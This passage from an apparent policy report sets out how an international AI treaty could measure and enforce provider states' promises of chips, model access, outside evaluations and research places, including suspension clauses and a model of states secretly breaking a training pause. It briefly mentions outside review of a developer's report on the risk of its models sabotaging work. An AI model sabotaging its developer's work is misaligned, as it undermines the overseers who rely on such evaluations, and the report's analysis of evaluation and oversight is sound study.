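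None of these evaluators answers to a foreign government, so the pledges give recipient states no rights. They do suggest what developers can tolerate. OpenAI has accepted six visitors from one organisation for four months, so a provider state would struggle to argue that two visitors for 20 days are unworkable. But to guarantee places for visitors, the provider would need legal power over its developers, for example by making the places a condition of its own pre-release review. The American review is voluntary, so the United States could not currently guarantee any places.

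### Test methods and the Shenzhen summit

The United States and China discussed sharing test methods in late 2026 but announced no agreement to do so. In September they agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and a dialogue on AI risks that would meet again by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as expecting to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release".

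China may have had priorities other than test methods. 玉渊谭天, a social media account linked to the Chinese state broadcaster, listed three topics for November in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What the November US–China AI dialogue will discuss"): the grading of risks, the reporting of incidents, and a larger role for China and other countries in AI discussions. Test methods were not on the list.

Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Chinese account of the meeting promised greater cooperation on AI, but the leaders announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement included this.

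The follow-up is also uncertain. Taiwan's United Daily News reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026) that the two governments had confirmed the next round of the dialogue for 27 November. But Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*, relaying the South China Morning Post, described the dialogue's status as unclear in early December. Bessent and his Chinese counterpart, He Lifeng, did not appear to have held a follow-up meeting on AI in Shenzhen. VOA (2026) had reported just before the summit that the incident channel was not yet working.

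Even a firm promise to share test methods could achieve very little, because a government could hand over a general description without the test questions or the scoring software. A better obligation would require the provider state to supply 400 tasks, the scoring software and its own result on an open model. The recipient's staff would run the test on the same model and should get within seven percentage points of that result. Random variation would produce a larger gap between two honest runs at most about one time in twenty. The provider could reasonably keep some questions secret, because developers could raise a model's score by training on them without improving the ability the test measures.

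### Taking part without learning anything

| How a provider could meet the number and withhold the benefit | Metric that best resists it |
|---|---|
| Offer a seat on a panel that never uses the model | Working days on which the evaluators could log in and run tests |
| Supply an earlier version than the one released | Match between results on the supplied model and on the released one |
| Open access a few days before launch | Working days before the first outside customer, counted for each model |
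| Forbid evaluators to inform their own government | Full reports that the government receives by a set date |

The treaty should count days of access separately for each model. Under a yearly total, a developer could give the evaluators 38 days with a minor update and two with its most powerful model, and still report 40. A developer may also cut the evaluators' access short by bringing a launch forward to beat a competitor. The treaty should count the lost days as a shortfall whatever the reason, so that the provider state either delays the launch or accepts the breach.

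Evaluators can check whether they received the same version that was released by repeating part of their work once the model is public. Suppose the copy they received solved 40% of 400 tasks and the public model solves 55% of them. A gap that large would arise by chance in far fewer than one in a thousand comparisons, so the developer either supplied a weaker model or improved it after the evaluation. A tolerance of seven percentage points would allow for chance. The tasks should be ordinary ones that safeguards don't block, because developers often adjust safeguards in the last weeks before release.

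A test of the released version would still miss what the model did earlier, inside the company. The parties could add a second period of access that begins when the developer's own staff start using the model widely. An outside auditor would have to confirm that date, as with access to models that a developer uses only internally.

Confidentiality terms are harder to measure, because an evaluator who has signed them may be unable to say that they are the problem. The treaty should therefore include the contract that evaluators sign as an annex. The contract could entitle evaluators to send their government an uncut report and give the developer ten working days to request cuts to the public version, for listed reasons such as trade secrets or instructions for an attack. The evaluators could then state in public whether the cuts affect their conclusions. METR has worked in a similar way with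 Anthropic, reading an unredacted report on the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's models and commenting on what the company removed.

Even with access, time and freedom to report, evaluators may find that the developer ignores them. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluation may achieve little if the findings have little influence on the developer's decisions. No provider state would give thirty governments a veto over each release, but it might agree that the developer must answer every serious finding in writing before launch. Recipients could easily count unanswered findings. The developer could still answer badly, but its answers would be on record if the model later caused harm.

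A small country may not have two people who can do the work, or may send them late. Evaluation days should count as delivered, as refused chips do, if the developer offered them on time and the recipient named nobody by an agreed deadline.

### Secrecy and security

Developers and governments have good reasons to exclude outsiders from evaluations. Evaluators who test a model with reduced safeguards may learn how to get dangerous help from it, and those who read internal documents may learn how a competitor trains its models. A foreign government might also send intelligence officers as evaluators. Officials in the recipient country would receive reports of unrepaired flaws, which could help attackers if leaked.

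In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed they were really dismissed over their communication with outside evaluators, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a copy of a CNBC report. OpenAI disputed this. One of the two wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Evaluators would learn little from interviewing frightened staff, so the contract should protect employees who answer their questions.

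Giving evaluators different levels of access would reduce most of these risks. Every evaluator could query the unreleased model through a monitored account. Vetted evaluators could test a copy with reduced safeguards on the developer's premises, and the developer would check their notes for attack instructions before the notes left the building. A smaller number could read internal documents and talk to staff. No evaluator would need a copy of the weights. Evaluators could give the technical details of serious flaws to the developer first, and to their government after a repair or after 30 days, whichever came sooner. The government should learn immediately that a flaw exists.

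Grades would also create a loophole, because the provider state could put every foreign evaluator in the lowest grade. The treaty should set the number of places in each grade, require a decision on each candidate within, say, 30 days, and let the recipient name a replacement for anyone the provider rejects. If the provider rejected three candidates in a row for one place, that place would count as undelivered. The provider would not have to reveal its intelligence about any candidate.

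The number of evaluators is a harder problem than secrecy. Two from each of thirty recipient states would put sixty foreign officials at every developer before every major launch, and no company could protect its secrets or get much work done. The recipients could instead appoint a joint team of six, the size of Apollo's team at OpenAI, which would report to all thirty governments. Each government would lose the chance to train its own staff this way and would have to trust colleagues from other countries. But if a developer shut the team out, all thirty states would have the same shortfall on the same day, and the provider state would find it much harder to wait out thirty suspensions than one.

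## Research partnerships and training places

Research cooperation is easy to announce. Two ministers can sign a memorandum, name a joint centre and promise to train young scientists before either treasury has set aside any money. The cooperation itself is much harder to measure, because both sides produce the result together and may need years to do so. If a joint project finds nothing, the provider state can blame bad luck or the recipient's scientists, sometimes correctly. A place on an evaluation team is easier to measure because it ends on a set date with a report.

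### What to count

| Metric | What the recipient state can check | How the number can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Money awarded | Grants signed with its institutions | The grants may fund topics that matter little to it |
| Funded places | Names of the people who went | A two-day seminar counts the same as a doctorate |
| Joint centres in operation | Staff, equipment and opening date | A centre can be one office and a website |
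| Shared rights in results | The contract for each project | The rights may cover only minor findings |
| Joint publications | Papers with authors from both states | Authors can add a colleague's name |

Publications are the closest of these to finished research, but they appear too late and are too few to support a trigger. By September 2026 Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme for 2021 to 2027, had awarded €61 billion in grants, and its projects had produced more than 32,300 peer-reviewed papers, according to The Brussels Times' *Horizon Europe gains €500m boost as EU expands research agenda*. That is about one paper for every €1.9 million. At that rate, a country whose researchers received €10 million would produce about five papers, and chance could easily make it three or eight.

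Money awarded is the best measure to start with, because each grant has an amount and a signature date. Shared rights work better as a condition than as a number, so a grant would count only if its contract let the recipient's institution use the results free of charge.

### What the UK pays and what its researchers win

Disputes after Brexit kept the UK from fully taking part in Horizon Europe for the programme's first three years. On 1 January 2024 the UK became an *associated country*, a non-member that pays to take part on nearly the same terms as members. The rules are in the Trade and Cooperation Agreement, the main UK-EU treaty since Brexit (published by the Council of the EU), and in FCDO's *Decision No 1/2023 of the Specialised Committee on Participation in Union Programmes* (2024). They are the closest working model for a measured research promise, because officials regularly compare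 what a state paid with what its researchers received and adjust a later payment if the two differ too much.

The UK's *operational contribution* is the Horizon budget multiplied by the ratio of UK GDP to EU GDP. It also pays a fee of 4% on top. Some of the budget goes on administration and other costs that nobody competes for, so the formula compares British winnings only with the part of the contribution that funds competitive grants:

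gap = grants won by UK institutions − contribution × (competitive grants ÷ total spending)

If the gap is negative and larger than 16% of the contribution, the EU deducts the amount above 16% from the UK's contribution two years later.

Suppose the Horizon budget is €5 billion and the British economy is a fifth the size of the EU's, so the UK contributes €1 billion plus a fee of €40 million. If competitive grants make up 90% of spending, its researchers would need to win €900 million to break even. Suppose they win €700 million, which is €200 million short. The UK absorbs the first €160 million of the gap, and its contribution falls by the remaining €40 million two years later. The table shows other results for the same year.

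| UK institutions win | Gap | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| €1,000 million | +€100 million | The UK pays extra if it is more than 8% ahead two years running |
| €820 million | −€80 million | None |
| €770 million | −€130 million | The UK can ask for a performance review (gap above 12%) |
| €700 million | −€200 million | Review, and €40 million off a later payment |
| €500 million | −€400 million | Review, and €240 million off a later payment |

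The terms favour the EU. The UK gets back only the part of a deficit above 16%, but after two years of surpluses above 8% it appears to owe the whole surplus. The 2020 agreement corrected for surpluses but did not automatically refund deficits. Negotiators spent much of 2023 on the refund, and Science|Business (2023) called the deal lopsided even with the refund included.

Two features of the refund would still be worth copying. It doesn't require anyone to decide who was at fault for the gap. It also covers only the excess, so it starts at zero and grows gradually, and a small measurement error changes the amount only slightly. Under a suspension trigger, the same error could determine whether a state stays bound.

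### Results so far

British researchers won €994 million in 2024, according to official statistics that the education site EdCentral reported in June 2026. UKRO (2026), the British research councils' office in Brussels, puts the UK's share of funding that year at 9.3%, up from 5.8% in 2023. The British economy is a little under a fifth the size of the EU's, and the UK's payment is added to the EU's own budget, so the UK was probably paying for around 15% of the programme. If both percentages cover the same grants, the UK's share of the funding was more than a third below its share of the cost.

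The British government therefore expected a refund. Science|Business' *UK expects Horizon Europe contribution clawback* (2025) reports that a budget document assumed one, but a Commission official said that the data to calculate an amount did not exist yet and that the Commission would apply the correction in 2026. At a joint meeting in December 2025, the UK said it expected the financial impact to be significant, according to minutes in the European Commission's *Specialised Committee on Participation in Union Programmes*. It also wanted the rules for correcting mistakes put in writing. The UK depends on the Commission's database for the amounts.

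The answer also depends on when officials count. Science|Business' *Statistics show the UK is losing out* put British winnings for 2024 at only about €300 million, less than a third of the later official figure, probably because institutions had not yet signed many of that year's grants. Measuring the trigger that early would have made the default look far worse than it was. The formula avoids this by using two years of data, but the UK waits two years for its money.

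The choice of metric matters just as much. In 2024 British institutions took 17.1% of the funding in the Marie Skłodowska-Curie schemes, which pay for doctoral training and research fellowships, more than those of any other country (EEAS's *UK-based researchers are once again the top beneficiaries of EU-funded post-doctoral fellowships*). Under a treaty that counted only funded places, British participation would have looked very successful. But UKRO reports that the UK won 6.2% of the money in the part of Horizon that mostly funds large international teams. Individuals can apply as soon as the rules allow, but teams need partners, and British universities had lost many of theirs.

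The EU can fairly say that it did not cause most of this decline. The UK government's *Statistics on UK Participation in EU Framework Programmes Report* dates its start to around the 2016 vote to leave, and reports signs of recovery in 2024, the first year of association. A trigger that required proof of the provider's fault would probably not have been met, even though the UK was clearly paying for much more than it got.

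Grants can also move between countries after they are awarded. UKRO describes a £10 million British pilot to help holders of European Research Council grants transfer to the UK. The correction formula uses the initial amount of each grant, so a later transfer should not change the result. A treaty should copy that rule to stop either side from improving its figures through later transfers.

### Rights to suspend and to leave

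The EU may suspend British participation if the UK doesn't pay, or if it significantly changes the entry rules or charges that apply to researchers in a way that disrupts the programme. Suspension takes effect 45 days after notice unless the two sides settle the matter first. British institutions then cannot win new grants, but existing grants continue and the UK's payment falls. Once the UK reports that it has fixed the problem, the EU has 30 days to assess the evidence. If the suspension lasts a year, the EU must either offer new terms or end the UK's participation.

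The same articles give the UK ways to leave but no right to pause. It may leave if the EU substantially changes the programme, raises its budget by more than 15% under certain conditions, or excludes British institutions from more than 10% of a year's budget. The UK may also leave over poor results, but this takes much longer. After a review, a joint committee has three months to propose remedies, which run for twelve months. The UK may give 45 days' notice only if the gap then exceeds 16%. Officials settle the 2024 figures in 2026, so the UK could hardly complete this process before late 2027, when the programme ends.

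The refund has the same weakness at the end of the programme. Corrections for the last two years reduce British payments to the next programme, FP10, if the UK joins it. Martin Smith of the Wellcome Trust, a medical research charity, told Science|Business that this was "a voucher for FP10, rather than a cheque in the post", but welcomed it as a sign of long-term cooperation. A recipient state that doubts whether its provider will stay in the agreement should insist on cash.

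Such a state would also need to replace the first half of the formula, because it contributes restraint rather than money. The treaty could set a notional contribution, say €100 million a year. If the state's researchers won €70 million, the shortfall would be €30 million, and the provider would owe the amount above €16 million, or €14 million, by a fixed date. The 16% band suits competitions that anyone might lose. A country with few strong universities would lose every year, even under fair rules, and should ask for a reserved sum instead.

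### China's July 2026 pledges

President Xi Jinping announced three offers to developing countries at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, a day after WAICO's founding agreement was signed, according to Xinhua's *China to provide 5,000 AI training opportunities for developing countries* (2026).

| Pledge | What it fixes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 places for AI training and seminars | The total, and a period of five years | Length, level, places per year, each country's share, who selects |
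| Mazu, an AI system for weather warnings, for 30 countries | The number of countries | The deadline, which countries, what counts as using it, who pays |
| AI application centres with six regional blocs | The six blocs | Sites, budgets, staff, opening dates |

Even the unit of the first pledge is unclear. Xinhua's English report gives 5,000 "opportunities", while its Korean report, *중 시진핑, WAIC서 글로벌 AI 발전 지원책 발표* (2026), gives 5,000 people. Somebody who attended five seminars would use five opportunities but count as one person. The length of each place matters more than the unit. The pledge would amount to 10,000 days of study if every place were a two-day seminar, and 10,000 years if every place were a two-year master's degree.

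China's offer of 5,000 training places has only an end date, so nobody could call the training late before July 2031. Even then, no single country could complain, because none has a set share. Divided evenly among the 29 countries that signed WAICO's founding agreement, the places would come to about 34 a year each, but Xi offered them to developing countries generally. If China selects the trainees, it can also favour friendly governments. Analysts quoted in Financial Express' *What is WAICO?* think China is trying to build a coalition around access to AI.

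The Mazu pledge covers 30 countries but may not have a deadline. AI Central's *China Plants The Flag* says the system will reach them over five years, while Xinhua gives no period. A weather service could also have the software installed and never use it. A better promise would require the national weather service to be running Mazu by a set date, with trained local staff, after the system had passed a test on recent storms that were not in its training data. Recipients would also want to know whether the system runs on their own computers, since China could switch off one that runs in Shanghai.

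China's offer is still more measurable than anything in the Pax Silica declaration, and the Chinese government can deliver it without waiting for a private company. China asked for no limits on AI development in return, so a country would lose little if China failed to deliver. A state that had accepted such limits would need a much more detailed offer. Kenya, for example, might ask for 20 places a year on master's courses or research stays of at least six months, with Kenyan universities choosing the candidates and the first group starting by 1 September 2027.

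### Four ways to shrink a partnership

The easiest way for a provider state to weaken a promise of training places is to replace long courses with short ones. Counting *person-years* prevents most of this. A promise of 100 person-years a year would require 100 one-year places or 200 half-year ones. The treaty also needs a minimum stay, because otherwise a state could reach the total with 2,600 two-week places.

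A government can also relabel an old project as new, as it can with existing aid. The Horizon correction counts only grants from the budget of the year in question, which excludes projects funded earlier. But a government could still close one programme to pay for another, so a research promise needs a baseline, as an aid promise does.

A joint centre can open without funding, so a treaty should count one only after the provider has paid the centre's annual budget, its staff are at work and scientists from the recipient state can use it. The treaty should also say which country can complain. Egypt belongs to the African Union, the Arab League and BRICS, three of the six blocs to which China has promised a centre, yet none of the three centres would be its own.

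Keeping partners out of the important work is the hardest of these to detect, but the Horizon rules include a numerical test for it. If the EU excludes British institutions from a competition outright, the UK's contribution falls in proportion. The UK can also claim a *quasi-exclusion*, where the conditions of a competition shut its institutions out in practice. It must object before the deadline for applications, and the joint committee examines the claim only if the British share of applications was at least 25% below its average in similar competitions over the previous three years. If British institutions usually send 8% of the applications, a drop to 5% is a fall of 37.5%, so the claim goes ahead. A drop to 6.5% is a fall of less than 19%, so the claim fails. Both sides sit on the committee, so the EU helps to judge its own conduct.

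The UK government had raised concerns that British institutions were excluded outright from competitions on quantum technology and space, which the EU had restricted on security grounds. By December 2025 the EU had accepted British assurances and opened restricted topics to British institutions. The UK still complained that the decisions came late, which makes it risky for a European university to choose a British partner. A treaty could deal with this by listing the open topics for several years ahead and counting a late decision as an exclusion.

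None of these rules covers research inside private companies. A provider state could open every public competition to the recipient's scientists while the most advanced AI research took place at firms that hold no such competitions.

### A jointly owned AI project

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes that the United States and its allies train the most advanced models together, in partnership with companies. He argues that a joint project could be more legitimate and secure, and less prone to misuse, than one run by a large company or a single country. It would begin with a pilot, and governments would increase their investment depending on the results. The main incentive to join would be access to advanced chips.

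The proposal assumes that more computing power will keep producing better models, and Belfield accepts that the case for it would be much weaker otherwise. He expected that a training run of 2×10²⁹ FLOP might be possible by 2030, after hundreds of billions of dollars of investment. That is 200,000 times the ceiling that Scher and colleagues propose. His project would therefore violate an agreement that stops everyone, unless the agreement exempted one shared developer. Under a general halt, a joint project could still run existing models and study how to make them safer.

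Cost is another obstacle. A 1% stake in a $200 billion project would cost $2 billion, so most recipient states could join only if the treaty counted their restraint as part of the payment.

The value of a stake depends on what members receive. If they only get access through an API and the computers are in the United States, a government that owns 1% of the model is not much safer than an ordinary customer, because an order like the one of June 2026 could presumably cut off its users too. To give the stake some value, the treaty could reserve 1% of the project's computing hours for that member's researchers and require a yearly check of whether they were offered that share.

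A licensed copy of the weights would survive such an order, and the recipient could check its date and hash. But each extra copy raises the risk of theft. If 30 members each held a copy, and each copy had an independent 1% chance of being stolen in a year, the chance of at least one theft that year would be about 26%. A licence could forbid members to alter the model, but it would not stop thieves from doing so.

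A better arrangement might be for members to use the API while a state that both sides trust keeps an encrypted copy, which it would release to members if the provider cut off their access for more than, say, 14 days. Members would then have a remedy that did not involve lifting their own limits on AI. The provider would have to deposit each new version on a fixed schedule, and members would need enough chips to run it. The state holding the copy would become an obvious target for spies and for pressure from the provider, and few governments may want the job.

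## Combining measures into a suspension clause

Chips, model access, money, evaluation and research each need their own metric, and a provider state may be late with one while it delivers the others on time. A suspension clause gives the recipient state a right to pause some of its duties based on these separate results. The clause needs a promised quantity, or *threshold*, with a due date, a tolerance band and a cure period. It also needs a *scope*, the list of duties the recipient may suspend.

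Suppose a provider promises 100,000 H100-equivalents by 1 July, with a 10% tolerance band and a 60-day cure period. If fewer than 90,000 are running on 1 July, the provider has until 30 August to make up the shortfall. If it doesn't, the recipient may suspend from 31 August.

The clause also has to define what cures a breach. Once a shortfall has passed the tolerance band, the provider should have to reach the full 100,000 chips. If a provider running 80,000 only had to reach 90,000, then 90,000 would become the real obligation. Smaller shortfalls should not trigger suspension, but they should carry over to the next year, so that a provider that delivers 92,000 chips one year owes an extra 8,000 the next.

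### Matching the suspension to the shortfall

The EU's pandemic recovery fund uses a suspension that grows with the shortfall, although there it is the payer that suspends. Member states receive instalments from the fund, which the European Court of Auditors (2024) put at €723.8 billion, if they meet agreed milestones and targets. An annex to the European Commission's *Recovery and Resilience Facility* (2023) gives the method for calculating the suspended amount.

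The Commission divides a country's total by its number of milestones and targets to get a unit value, which is €229 million for a country with €40 billion and 175 milestones and targets. It multiplies the unit value by a coefficient for importance, which is 5 for a milestone that requires a reform to take legal effect, for example, and 0.5 for the smallest investments. For investment targets, it reduces the result in proportion to what the country has achieved, so a government that met 80% of an ordinary target would have about €46 million suspended. The amount suspended can't exceed the instalment, unless the country has failed to set up the financial controls it promised, in which case the Commission suspends the whole instalment and all later ones.

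The scheme also has a tolerance band, which lets the Commission accept minimal deviations in amount, form, timing or substance, according to the text on EU Monitor. Under its cure period, Czechia would have six months after a suspension to complete its missing milestones, and would then receive the suspended money (IEU Monitoring, 2025).

If the penalty depends on the number of milestones, dividing a plan into 350 instead of 175 halves the penalty for missing any one. The European Court of Auditors found that payments from the EU's Recovery and Resilience Facility do not necessarily reflect the number and importance of the milestones behind them. The Council of the EU gives 31 August 2026 as the fund's deadline for completing milestones and 31 December for the last payments, so a six-month cure period starting in October would end after the final payment date. An AI treaty with a fixed term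 would have the same problem with its last deliveries.

A state can suspend 20% of a payment more easily than 20% of a limit on training. An AI treaty could still borrow the method by giving each sharing obligation a weight. Out of 100 points, compute might get 40, model access and payments 20 each, and evaluation and research 10 each. A provider that delivered 70,000 of the 100,000 chips it owed would fall short by 30% of the 40 compute points, or 12 points.

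| Total shortfall | What the recipient may do |
|---|---|
| Up to 20 points | Suspend the same percentage of its financial contributions |
| 20 to 50 points | Suspend all contributions, and stop seeking approval for training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, which it must still report |
| Over 50 points | All of this, and give notice of withdrawal |

The treaty should also treat an obligation as wholly undelivered if the provider withholds the logs or accounts needed to measure it, much as the Commission treats missing financial controls.

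The list of duties that a recipient may suspend does not include the 10²⁴ ceiling. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, argues that relaxing a ceiling of this kind should depend on whether states have dealt with the risks of advanced AI. A late shipment of chips is not evidence that they have. Finke also warns that companies with a stake in AI would work to satisfy any such condition regardless of its purpose. If missed deliveries could lift the ceiling, AI firms in a recipient state would have a reason to obstruct them.

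Withdrawal ends the ceiling for the state that leaves. Finke would allow it only after extraordinary events, but rates such clauses low on verifiability, meaning how clearly everyone can tell that the condition has been met. If the condition were a shortfall of more than 50 points, both sides could calculate whether it had been met. A withdrawal clause is still risky, because a state that leaves over undelivered benefits becomes free to train dangerous models. Without one, however, recipients would be permanently bound to a provider that has stopped delivering, and few would sign on those terms.

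### Separate triggers, an index or two failures

Under *separate triggers*, a failure on any one obligation allows some suspension. This rule is easy to understand, but each added measure makes a false trigger more likely. If each of five measures has a 5% chance of a false trigger in a given year, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false trigger is 23%.

A *single index* combines all the measures into one score, for example with the weights above and a trigger below 90 points. The provider can save money by cutting whatever the index undervalues. It could cancel every evaluation place and still score 90, or run only 80,000 of the 100,000 chips and score 92, although that shortfall is twice the tolerance band. If the index gives credit for over-delivery, a payment 50% above the promised amount would offset 25,000 missing chips. Drafters can prevent this offsetting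 by capping each measure at 100%.

Requiring two measures to fail before suspension cuts the yearly chance of a false trigger to about 2%, but it would also let a provider withhold one benefit indefinitely. Suppose the provider defaults only on compute, and the compute measure detects this 90% of the time. The recipient could suspend only if another measure also failed by mistake, so it would have a remedy about 17% of the time.

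The weights allow a better combination, in which each obligation keeps its own trigger and its points determine how much the recipient may suspend. A false trigger on research places would let one recipient suspend at most a tenth of its contributions to the provider. No obligation carries more than 40 points, so a recipient could withdraw only if the provider failed at least two.

### Repairs for loopholes

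Each delivery count needs a *usability test* to show that the recipient can use what arrived. For chips, the test might be that the recipient's own institutions can log in and that a standard job runs across the whole cluster. The provider should have to pass both the count and the test. If the clause allowed suspension only when the provider failed both, a shipment of useless chips would pass the count, and the recipient could never suspend.

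A fixed allocation would shrink relative to the leaders' compute as that compute grows, so the treaty might multiply each year's allocation by the measured growth of the ten largest AI supercomputers. Growth by a factor of 1.6 would raise an allocation of 100,000 chips to 160,000.

An index can fail, though. Scott and Triantis (2006), in *Anticipating Litigation in Contract Design*, describe a 1970s dispute over a contract in which Eastern Air Lines and Gulf Oil tied the price of jet fuel to a crude oil price listed in a trade publication. Government regulation after the oil crisis left the listed price out of step with the market, and the court declined to choose a replacement. Scott and Triantis suggest that the contract could have added "any other appropriate index". Supercomputer owners might stop publishing their figures, so an AI treaty should name a fallback, such as growth in chip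 makers' total shipments. The treaty should also set a minimum and maximum for the yearly increase.

With *escrow*, a third party holds a deposit from the provider, returns it only if the provider keeps its promise, and otherwise gives it to the recipient. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, consider escrow for a different purpose, as a way to show that the United States would not use powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival. They call the idea speculative and see several difficulties. If the deposit comes back on a fixed date, a government can break its promise the next day. The deposit is also hard to size, because a sum large enough to deter may be politically impossible, and one that looks large today may be trivial to a state that AI has made much richer.

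One proposed answer to the timing problem is to deposit computing power. The United States could place chips in a country over which it has little control and keep using them remotely, so the deposit would never have to end. If the United States broke its commitment, the host could seize or destroy the chips.

A chip deposit would suit sharing obligations better than the purpose Patell and Guest had in mind, since it only has to cover a missed delivery. A provider could keep 30,000 H100-equivalents in a third state, where its companies would use them. If the provider defaulted, the host would transfer the accounts to the recipient. The chips would cost about $940 million at the 2025 price, but the provider would lose little while it met its obligations. A cash deposit of the same size would be easier to arrange, but the recipient might find no chips to buy if the provider had stopped exports.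 A chip deposit would also cover the final delivery, when a threat to suspend no longer works. The provider might still press the host to return the chips, which is a reason to choose a host that doesn't depend on the provider.

### A general clause against circumvention

Drafters can't foresee every loophole, so they may want a general clause that forbids a provider to withhold the benefit while meeting the numerical targets. Scott and Triantis explain that such a clause gives a promisor less reason to concentrate on one number, because the promisor doesn't know which evidence will settle a future dispute. They cite an economist's observation that baseball teams avoid paying players per home run, since a player might then try for home runs when the team needs something else. Bonuses more often depend on broad honours, such as selection for the All-Star team.

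Commercial lenders combine specific and general terms. A typical loan agreement lists specific defaults, such as missing a payment or letting the insurance on important assets lapse. Many also let the lender demand early repayment if it believes in good faith that the borrower may not repay. Borrowers could exploit gaps in the list if it were the only protection, while a lender with only the general term would have too much discretion and might call in a loan to lend the money elsewhere at a higher rate.

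The list also affects how courts read the general term, which they usually limit to things similar to the listed items. In one case, a lease allowed the landlord to end it "for good cause" and gave examples such as unpaid rent and serious damage. The court held that keeping a dog in breach of the lease was not good cause. Parties can avoid this result by writing that the general term "includes but is not limited to" the examples. An AI treaty could forbid "any measure that substantially deprives the recipient of a listed benefit, including but not limited to remote shut-off, substitution of an inferior model and the withdrawal of existing aid".

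The objection is that a vague term brings back the disputes that precise metrics were supposed to end. Even if both governments agreed that a model answers twenty times more slowly in the recipient state than in the provider's, they could still disagree about whether slow answers "substantially deprive" anybody of access. The provider would read the phrase narrowly, as Ford read Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Scott and Triantis also had in mind companies that can sue each other, whereas a government that never expects to lose a dispute has little reason to fear a vague term.

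This objection is strong enough that the general clause should not permit the full range of suspension. A recipient could invoke it to demand that the provider either end the measure or accept a new usability test within 60 days. If the provider did neither, the recipient could count a fixed shortfall of five points. The dispute would then be over 5% of one state's contributions, and a successful complaint would produce a precise rule for next time. The provider would also risk little the first time it used each new trick, but that is probably unavoidable if vague language is to be kept from triggering the larger remedies.

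### How long a cure period can be

A cure period protects a provider from suspension over an ordinary delay, but the recipient loses use of the chips in the meantime. A provider could switch on its chips 59 days late every year, withholding 16% of the promised hours, and never face suspension. The treaty could prevent this by capping cure days at, say, 90 in any three years. If the leading supercomputers keep growing 2.5-fold a year, a 60-day delay also shrinks an allocation by about 14% relative to them, which is more than the 10% tolerance band.

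Much shorter limits apply when the breach is secret AI development. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two rival countries that pause AI development while their stocks of computing power keep growing. The weaker one is six months behind. If it secretly resumes on the first day of the pause, it catches up with the halted leader in 12 months. If it waits a year, its larger stock of chips lets it catch up in 8.61 months, and if it waits two years, it needs 5.74 months. The leader therefore has less time to respond as the pause goes on, although the visible gap between the two hasn't changed.

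Gan then calculates how much monitoring would deter cheating. With the example's payoffs, about a 32% chance of being discovered before catching up deters a country. That takes an average of 0.383 ÷ *w* findings a month, where *w* is the catch-up time in months. Each country gains 1.5 units from cooperating, and monitoring costs 27 units for each monthly finding, so neither will pay for more than 1.5 ÷ 27, or 0.056 findings a month. Deterrence therefore costs more than cooperation is worth once the catch-up time falls below 6.89 months, which happens 18.9 months into the pause in the example.

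| Months the leader needs to restart | Catch-up time needed for the agreement to hold | Last month at which it holds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.89 months | 18.9 |
| 1 | 7.89 months | 14.8 |
| 2 | 8.89 months | 10.9 |

If the treaty gave a country two months to cure a breach of the training limits before others could respond, the agreement would hold for eight months less. Cure periods should therefore apply only to sharing obligations. Notice periods for withdrawal also delay a response. Finke recommends four months' notice, because developers have built a frontier data centre in about that time and a state should be able to leave before an outsider overtakes it. But if withdrawal on those terms were the only answer to cheating by a member, catch-up time would have to be at least 10.89 months. By Gan's figures, it would reach that limit at roughly month four of the pause. A treaty therefore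 needs a faster response to secret training than to any other breach.

These dates depend on payoffs and costs that Gan chose for illustration. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to month 31.8, and doubling it rules the agreement out from the start. The model covers two close rivals, while most recipient states would be much further behind. The direction of the result is more reliable than the dates, and it implies that any fixed response time will eventually be too slow.

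The model also bears on two of the other repairs. The agreement holds until month 18.9 if compute doubles every six months, but only until month 10.9 if it doubles every three. Tying chip allocations to the frontier could speed up compute growth in recipient states, so the treaty might instead fix the number of chips suitable for training and let only inspected hours for running finished models rise with the frontier. If the weaker country verifiably matches the leader's safety work, cooperation becomes safer and the agreement holds until month 25.5, so research places in AI safety may help to preserve it.

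A missed delivery could also be an early sign that the provider has diverted the promised chips to a secret training run. The recipient should be able to request an inspection as soon as the due date passes, without waiting for the cure period to end.

### An invented clause and three cases

Suppose a provider state makes one recipient the following promises, with a 10% tolerance and a 60-day cure period for each.

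| Obligation | Promise | Level at which the cure period starts |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | 100,000 usable H100-equivalents by 1 July | Fewer than 90,000 |
| Model access | Release lag of at most 30 days, interruptions of at most 14 days | Lag over 33 days, interruption over 15.4 days |
| Payment | 0.5% of AI companies' audited revenue by 31 March | Less than 0.45% |
| Evaluation | Four places of 15 working days before each major release | Fewer than 54 evaluator-days |
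| Research | 200 places a year | Fewer than 180 |

A chip is "usable" if the recipient's institutions can log in to it and it passes the standard job. The other four obligations have no usability test in this draft.

**A two-month licensing delay.** The provider's export office issues its licences late, and all the chips start work on 1 September, 62 days after the due date. The 60-day cure period ends on 30 August, so the recipient may suspend on 31 August. The shortfall that day is the full 40 points, enough to suspend all contributions and the approval rule for training runs. Triggering the clause here is best treated as a mistake, because the provider delivers everything the next day. A cure period of two months instead of 60 days would have ended on 1 September, and the chips would have arrived within it.

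The recipient lost 62 days of computing, about 149 million H100-equivalent-hours. The clause could extend the cure period by 30 days if the chips are already on site. It could also require the provider to replace the lost hours, which would take about 17,000 extra chips over a year. Any suspension should end automatically on delivery.

A provider could comply with these obligations in letter only. It could install 100,000 chips on time but reserve 45,000 for its own companies. It could release a new model in the recipient state after 20 days, but with answers that take twenty times as long as at home. It could pay the full 0.5% and cut older aid by the same amount. It could also give four evaluators 15 days each on an earlier version of the model, and offer the 200 research places as two-day seminars.

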